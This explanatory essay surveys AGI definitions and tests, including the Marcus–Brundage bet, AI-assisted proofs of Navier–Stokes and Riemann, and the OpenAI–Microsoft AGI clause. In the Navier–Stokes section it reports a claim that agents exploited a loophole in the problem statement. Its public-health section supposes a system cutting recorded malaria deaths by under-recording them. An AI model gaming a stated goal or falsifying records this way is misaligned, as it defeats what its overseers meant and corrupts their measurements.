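Hassabis's test is a single feat, whereas Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus is a scientist and well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

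A panel of judges will decide, but it has not yet had to. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the public evidence as of early December 2026.

| | Task | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Undecided. A fair trial needs films that came out after the model's training |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Undecided. The novels must also be new to the model |
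| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Undecided. One good obituary would not show reliability |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Strong evidence, but from small games |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Undecided. Someone must look up every case cited |
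| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert | Undecided. Agents finish long software tasks, but "bug-free" is a stricter standard |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | No clear success |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | No clear success |
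| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Partial. Historic results in mathematics, with people involved |
| 10 | Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Nearly met |

The evidence on video games is that GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 when its software preserved its reasoning. The games in that benchmark were unfamiliar to it, as the task requires, but commercial games are far larger.

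The tenth task looked hard in 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, in 11 days with limited human guidance. After discussion with mathematicians, Marcus and Brundage had made the task easier by limiting it to proofs that rest on results already in Lean's libraries or within a few pages of them. Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder than the task requires. But they also wanted success on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas, and one translation doesn't show that.

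The bet sets a standard between the abilities of an ordinary adult and those of a genius. Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could be expected to do four of the ten tasks, that two are expert work, and that four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. A system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four. If one of those was translating proofs, the other would have to be writing a great book, writing a great screenplay or making a great discovery.

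They also allowed some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. They wanted each task to require modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. The ten tasks therefore barely test the fourth kind of work, and none requires one system to coordinate a large staff.

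*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

### Three results in mathematics

The ninth task is the closest to a world-scale problem, and the best candidates for it come from mathematics.

| Result in 2026 | What people did | What did the work | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, 8 September | Chose the problem, gave its variants to different groups of agents and redirected them | About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model | A Lean version written by GPT-6 Astra |
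| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Supplied about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each | An unreleased OpenAI model | Computer-checkable code for about 45% |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Levent Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach | Anthropic's Claude | Several independent proof checkers |

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge divides the credit. He started in an easier setting and steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end of the argument. So he chose the problem himself but was only partly responsible for the idea.

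The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, adds that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and came without a written paper. Alpöge posted a 76,000-line version five days later.

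Nobody could have read the original proof line by line, so confidence in it depends on the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Several checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the reasoning.

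Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the same checks on the first day. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but that is no reason to doubt the results, which come from ordinary programs that apply fixed rules.

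Even this proof doesn't refute Zahavy, because a proof from standard axioms is entirely deduction, which he accepts that language models can do. But finding the proof required picking the few useful steps from all those the rules allow, and mathematicians often do that by inventing a concept. Zahavy's sharp line between deducing and leaping therefore describes finished proofs better than it describes the search for them.

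The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, wants more than correctness. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it calls the Riemann announcement historic but expects an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding". That understanding matters to mathematics, but a correct proof is equally good evidence of what AI can do even if few people yet understand it.

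### What OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

`∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f`

Here u is the velocity of the fluid, p its pressure (divided by its density), ν its viscosity and f any external force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, internal friction and the external force. A further equation keeps the fluid's volume constant. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

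OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth force and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it blows up. The account is unusually detailed about who did what. On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents soon settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and later used the coding tool Codex to share the most useful insights between groups. A proof came about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate and check it.

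People and agents thus shared the work of coordination. Agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem within their groups, but people decided which problem deserved the computing power and prompted the groups to exchange ideas. OpenAI also benefited from other people's mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a method for building a force that would trigger a blow-up.

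The main complaint is about that force. If f were zero, OpenAI's fluid would never start to move. Version C of the official problem allows a force, so the result meets its wording, but most experts cared about blow-up without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, "The most important problem is unsolved." Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not be extended to the case without a force.

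Howlett writes that the model found and exploited a loophole. By OpenAI's account, its staff had given version C to some of the agents, so people had already pointed those agents towards it. Either way, the agents met the condition they were given, which was not quite the one researchers in the field had in mind.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November. By 4 December the Clay Institute had awarded no prize and was still following how mathematicians' understanding developed. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

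Buckmaster and Alpöge were also behind the rumour. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models. As with the 1930 model, originality is hard to test because outsiders can't be sure what the system had already learned. Even just knowing that a problem has been solved helps others decide where to spend their money.

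Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison calculated that all the text the agents wrote for every problem would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of that, or $6.5 million, well over the $1 million that Marcus and Brundage suggested for a task.

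### Most of the problems stayed unsolved

The 722 manuscripts come closer to showing what a system does without human guidance. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That would be an enormous output for a human career, and for most of it people did little beyond supplying the problem.

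Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a mistaken sign. According to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code that a proof checker could test. For the other 400 or so, readers had to rely on older methods, such as checking by a specialist.

A 9% success rate is excellent when answers are easy to check. A mathematician can run a proof checker on a hundred attempts and keep the nine that pass, losing only computing time on the others. Ideas for drugs are harder to check, because a researcher cannot give a hundred of them to patients to see which ones work.

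### A drug that has to wait for its patients

Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, shows the difference. Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find it, gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. A Phase 3 trial is normally the last large test before a regulator decides on approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

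Three years is about 300 times as long as the 88 hours OpenAI's agents needed. More computing power would shorten the wait very little, because doctors have to find patients, treat them and see what happens to their lungs. A drug might take two years to design and eight to test. If AI cut the design work to a week, the whole process would still take just over eight years, making it only about 1.25 times as fast.

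AI can help with parts of the testing, for example by finding suitable patients sooner. 张 also describes research groups building laboratories where AI plans experiments, robots carry them out and the results lead to new hypotheses. But AI can't make a scarred lung change faster, and some side effects appear only after years. A system with a perfect understanding of the disease might need fewer trials because it would rarely pick the wrong drug, but regulators would still want to see the drug work in people.

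Human scientists wait just as long, so the delay is not evidence that AI lacks intelligence. But it does mean that tests of world-scale ability in medicine take years to produce results. If the trial goes well, its result will show in about 2030 that an AI system from several years earlier helped find a good drug, while chemists, doctors and patients did much of the rest of the work.

### Is this a test for superintelligence?

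No person can cure a disease or run a large company alone, or write both a Pulitzer-calibre novel and an Oscar-calibre screenplay while making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Critics say that if AGI means human-level ability, a test that every human fails is too hard. A reader commenting on the Marcus–Brundage bet made this point about tasks seven to nine, calling them close to superintelligence. Chen and colleagues likewise leave revolutionary discoveries out of their requirements.

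Hassabis replies in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* by defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, "And I mean all." He says it should be able to produce the theories of a new Einstein or the music of a new Mozart. People have done these things, so human minds can do them. Legg's "full AGI" rests on the same idea.

The reply runs together two claims that sound alike:

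- For every great achievement, there is some person who managed it.
- There is some person who managed every great achievement.

A machine that matched Einstein at physics and Mozart at music would do only what humans have done, but no human has ever done both. Hassabis can define AGI this way, but he then needs another word for a machine that is as capable as a bright, versatile adult, and such a machine would already change a great deal. A system might also pass his 1911 test and be hopeless at most other things, so a pass would not show the breadth he demands.

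Others reply that one person is the wrong comparison, because institutions rather than lone chemists cure diseases, and an AI system can run as many copies at once as an institution has staff. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, which is far more than a single mathematician could do. A fairer comparison would give an AI system and a human institution the same problem, budget and deadline.

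Solving world-scale problems would be a good test of whether AI can replace an institution, which is roughly what OpenAI's top level describes, but a poor test of general intelligence. A nurse is no less intelligent for being unable to run a hospital, and a hospital full of narrow specialists may do things that none of them could do alone. What a large group of agents can do depends partly on how well somebody has organised them.

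The objection is much weaker if we test the five kinds of work separately and at an ordinary scale. A competent doctoral student finds a modest question worth asking, has a modest new idea, works with a few colleagues, carries out an experiment and decides whether the result means anything. A system that could do all of this in an unfamiliar field would show the abilities behind a great discovery without having to make one. A system that proved famous theorems but never noticed a question worth asking would lack an ability that many students have.

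### From proofs to public health

Success in mathematics supports some claims about open-ended problems more than others. It shows that AI can handle very long chains of reasoning and find ideas that experts had missed. Both abilities would help in designing a vaccine or a better battery. Those projects also include many questions with clear answers, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein.

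However, the skill doesn't carry over evenly. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. The same model scored less than half that on AutomationBench's office workflows. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning, but someone who had seen only the mathematics score would probably have expected a higher score on the office workflows.

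Public health lacks the conditions that made the mathematics possible. Suppose a government asks a system to reduce deaths from malaria in a poor region. The system cannot try ten thousand policies and discard the failures, because each one affects people's lives. Results take years, and a wet season or a change of government may have a larger effect than the policy. The goal is also unsettled. Saving the most lives might mean concentrating on the towns, where clinics are close together, and leaving remote villages with nothing, and people have to decide whether that is acceptable.

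The dispute over Navier–Stokes suggests that a system could meet a stated goal without solving the intended problem. The agents satisfied an official statement that mathematicians had written carefully, but many experts still felt that the real question remained. A health ministry's targets are far less precise. A system told to cut recorded malaria deaths could succeed by recording fewer of the deaths that occur, and there would be no proof checker to compare the result with what the ministry meant.

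A ministry could still test such a system by letting it plan the malaria programme in 40 districts picked at random, leaving 40 others to ministry staff with the same budget, and having independent surveyors count deaths from all causes in both groups. The surveyors' counts would reveal if the system had merely improved the records. The test would take years and be more expensive than 88 hours of computing, but it would measure the system's effect on public health.

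Nobody can test two global climate policies side by side, because there is only one atmosphere. A system could show that it predicts next year's crop failures or designs a cheaper solar panel. But nobody could directly observe whether its hundred-year plan was better than the alternatives, even after the hundred years.

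## Has the definition of AGI moved, and who moved it?

When OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, several mathematicians replied that the important version was still open. People who think AI gets too little credit call this the AI effect, in which people stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. In Musser's account, the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, in a way that kept the two apart. He thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to erase that boundary.

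Dates help to test both accusations. If someone asks for a new ability after a machine has met the old standard, it matters whether anyone had asked for it before. The mathematicians do well on this test, since most specialists had always cared about fluids without an external force. The reason for a change matters too. Finding that a test measures the wrong thing is a good reason to drop it. It is harder to defend raising a standard because a machine has met it, or lowering one to announce a success.

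### Tests that measured something else

Melanie Mitchell, who studies machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, gave the standard example in Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025). Before Deep Blue, people assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess better than a grandmaster. Deep Blue did it but could do nothing else. The assumption was a factual claim about what chess requires, and it was false, so people could give up chess as a test without changing their idea of general intelligence.

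Mitchell says the same of conversation, but that case is less clear. Nobody thinks Deep Blue was generally intelligent, whereas some serious researchers think language models are. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and rejected the Turing test as a criterion, partly because recent language models had passed some versions of it. By itself, that argument is circular, because a pass shows that the test is too easy only if we already know that the models are not AGI.

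However, Morris and colleagues had separate evidence that the models were still weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts. They also pointed out how easily people are fooled, which ELIZA had shown in the 1960s, so most of the case against the test predated the machines that passed it.

### Bars that rose

Ben Goertzel is a better example of someone raising the standard for AGI. In 2007, he and Cassio Pennachin accepted passing the Turing test as a sufficient sign of AGI. Language models have since passed for human in five- and fifteen-minute conversations. Yet Musser now lists Goertzel among the researchers who think today's machines fall short, in his case because they lack a creative spark, which the 2007 definition did not mention. Goertzel could answer that he had a longer and tougher test in mind, and his robot student test, which dates from at least 2012, requires much more than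 talk. But if he once thought a pass was sufficient, he should explain why these passes don't count.

Gary Marcus changed his list of five tasks before any machine had managed them all. Morris and colleagues record that he proposed the original list in 2022, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. His 2024 bet with Miles Brundage dropped the cooking, kept the other four (on films, novels, programming and proofs) and added six more, including Nobel-calibre discoveries. The new list is harder overall, though it no longer requires a robot. Brundage, who bet that machines would succeed, agreed to the change. The terms are now fixed until the end of 2027, so neither man can adjust them to fit the latest model.

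### Bars that fell

In January 2025, Mitchell predicted that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence" by announcing that whatever they had at the end of the year was clearly AGI. She also noted that companies now speak of "cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical work such as fixing a pipe or a roof.

The restriction to cognitive tasks is older than the companies' claims. Turing left out physical skills in 1950. According to Morris and colleagues, the phrase about cognitive tasks that people can typically do comes from Shane Legg and Goertzel, who used it years before ChatGPT. But the restriction favours one older tradition over another, since Gubrud's factories and Nilsson's cleaning jobs involved physical work.

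OpenAI's charter has kept the same definition of AGI in copies going back to March 2019, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Other people have loosened the definition when describing it. Fortune (2025), for example, said OpenAI defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. Fortune's version requires only that the machine match people, where the charter requires it to outperform them. It also leaves out physical work and the requirement that the system be highly autonomous. A program that wrote excellent reports whenever someone asked for one would come much closer to meeting Fortune's version than the charter's.

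### Grading instead of a finishing line

Morris and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, tried to end the argument by replacing the single threshold with a scale that has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

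| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
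| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's grade is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. A system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at mathematics and programming but only 30% of them at most other tasks is still at the Emerging level, however high its average.

Several rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels on this scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and Morris and colleagues place that pair's definition at Emerging. Legg's older definition corresponds roughly to Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso. Two people who seemed to disagree in 2023 about whether AGI existed may therefore have agreed about what the machines could do but used "AGI" to mean different levels.

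Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. They separated it because people choose how much freedom to give a system, and may sensibly give a capable one very little. Their example of a full agent is an autonomous personal assistant, which is close to the system that manages the nurse's affairs, and they thought it would probably need Virtuoso AGI. On their account, a system could be AGI without running anybody's life, although some abilities it would need for that, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, count towards generality. Below the superhuman level, they always compare the system with individual people, so it doesn't have to match the output of a research institute.

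The scale can't yet settle an argument about a particular model, because Morris and colleagues didn't specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. They said only that they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. Someone who wanted to call a new model Competent AGI could still choose tasks it does well on.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for AGI. Its 33 authors, who include Marcus and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, complain that the term acts "as a constantly moving goalpost". They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They divide intelligence into ten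 broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. They break each ability into narrower ones and describe tasks for each, many adapted from tests for people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
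| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Planning is worth one point out of 100, as part of on-the-spot reasoning, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99. The sample problem is a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights connect London with each of the other cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days has to count toward both cities. One solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. GPT-5 earned the point for planning.

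A life planner also needs to store long-term memories. The tasks that test this include recalling a grocery list and applying a user's preferences over time without a reminder, and both models scored zero on this ability. Developers often compensate by giving a model a very long text, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". They argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The shop manager Luna, which forgot its own policy on lateness, fits that description.

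The score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues does not cover world-scale work. They give AIs that can do such work separate names. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, "Recursive AI" can carry out all AI research by itself, and "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely and acquire its own resources. They say that some such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

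When points are added up, strengths can hide a crippling weakness, a problem that Morris and colleagues' minimum avoids. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they advise reporting all ten scores. They also concede that other weightings would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't make clear whether performing when prompted is enough. This is the oracle problem again, since a machine might score 100 and still never notice that a grant deadline was about to pass.

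### DeepMind's second attempt

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which also divides intelligence into ten faculties and includes planning among the executive functions. Evaluators would give the same private tasks to a system, which could not have seen them in training, and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then plot where the system falls among the adults on each faculty. The paper includes no scores for real models because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties.

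Legg is a co-author of both DeepMind papers, and the human standard differs between them. In 2023 it was skilled adults, and in 2026 it is adults in general, which is easier to beat. But the newer profile is demanding in another way. By definition, only half of the sample can be above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share of people above the median on all of them would be

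`0.5^10 ≈ 0.001`

or about one person in a thousand. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but a machine that beat the median everywhere would still be more of an all-rounder than most people. Burnell and colleagues do not say that such a machine would be AGI.

### September 2026

All three frameworks were public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age, he added that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The AGI Society quotes a firmer remark from Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*: "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,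 wrote that AGI had arrived.

The AGI Society pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. It is therefore hard to accuse them of lowering the standard for AGI. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay on what would count as AGI's arrival, 吴 (2026) distinguishes the claim that Astra is AGI, which people can check against stated conditions, from the claim that an AGI era has begun, which is a judgment about history and is far more open to interpretation.

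Brockman's own company, OpenAI, defines AGI in its charter. By that definition his claim looks premature, because Astra completed fewer than half of the office workflows in AutomationBench, though a benchmark score does not directly compare it with employees. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

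Huang's standard has shifted more visibly. 吴 recalls that Huang said in 2024 that AGI might come within five years if it meant passing almost any exam people had devised. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought it had been achieved. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he cited the popularity of AI agents then. In September he pointed to a new model, although by his own account AGI had already existed for six months. He did not argue that models now passed the exams he had in mind, a claim others could have tested.

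Brockman had emphasized Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize had warned that even a near-perfect score should not count as proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His challenge would be easy to take up, and it resembles Legg's proposed search for tasks that people can ordinarily do and a system cannot.

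The AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of older proposals, including Turing's game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Marcus–Brundage tasks. It found evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. The comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers can't explain. The society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger, unreleased model, so it is little evidence of what Astra can do. A company can reasonably describe an "era" by what all its models have done, but a claim that one model is AGI needs evidence about that model.

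### What a declaration used to be worth

For several years, calling something AGI could have changed who had the right to sell OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison explains that under the partnership's AGI clause, Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI existed. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been achieved, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature announcement. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer a less demanding definition of AGI than Microsoft would want.

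The charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute over money. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, quoted by Willison, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Conversely, a generally intelligent system with many cheap competitors might never earn $100 billion. The threshold makes little sense as a measure of intelligence, but it is easier to understand as a contract term, since it kept OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before its systems could earn enough to repay those investors.

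Microsoft and OpenAI published new terms on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and much less depended on the verdict than before. The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
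| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

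The April statement doesn't contain the term AGI. It says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause no longer applied. The Decoder also reported that the clause had been dropped. Two months earlier, the companies had said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

By September, a declaration of AGI would no longer have ended Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's payments. The companies had removed this strong financial reason to announce AGI early, so the contract can't explain why Brockman made his claim. They had also removed the expert panel, the only body with the job of checking a formal declaration.

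Other financial interests remained, including Nvidia's. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way. 吴 adds that in September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, though the plan was not final. If buying more chips produced AGI, customers have a reason to buy still more. None of this shows that Huang was wrong, and sceptics known for doubting AI have reputations to protect. Because both sides have something at stake, there is good reason to ask either one for a test that it named in advance.

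### Was there ever one goal?

Mitchell told Science Friday that people have defined AGI in so many ways that it has almost lost any rigorous meaning. She also doubts that humans have general intelligence. She thinks we have particular kinds of intelligence suited to our environments, and that intelligence is an umbrella term for many abilities. Walsh suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test for it. Rebecca Johnson argues that without a stable definition of AGI, there is nothing to judge Astra against.

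Mitchell doubts that human intelligence is general, which is a better objection to the name "AGI" than to the goal. Even if people's abilities suit only certain environments, researchers could still try to build a machine that matches them, and most definitions since 2007 amount to this. Her point about the number of definitions is harder to answer. She mentions another ideal that inspired many AI researchers, the computer in *Star Trek*, which answers any question correctly. It doesn't pass for human or run anyone's affairs, but people can trust its answers, a quality that few of the better-known definitions of AGI mention.

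Even so, a vague goal can guide research while it is far off. Someone driving from Scotland to London knows which way to go without knowing exactly where the city begins. Similarly, researchers in 2007 could agree that neither ELIZA nor Deep Blue was AGI and work towards something much broader. They didn't need to decide about a machine like Astra, which is AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard but not by Hassabis's.

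The comparison works well if the definitions describe one place with blurred edges, and less well if they describe several places that lie in the same direction. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores give some support to each view. Seven of the ten abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, as they might if a single kind of progress improved most of them. But the score for storing long-term memories, which managing a life depends on and a short conversation hardly needs, stayed at zero.
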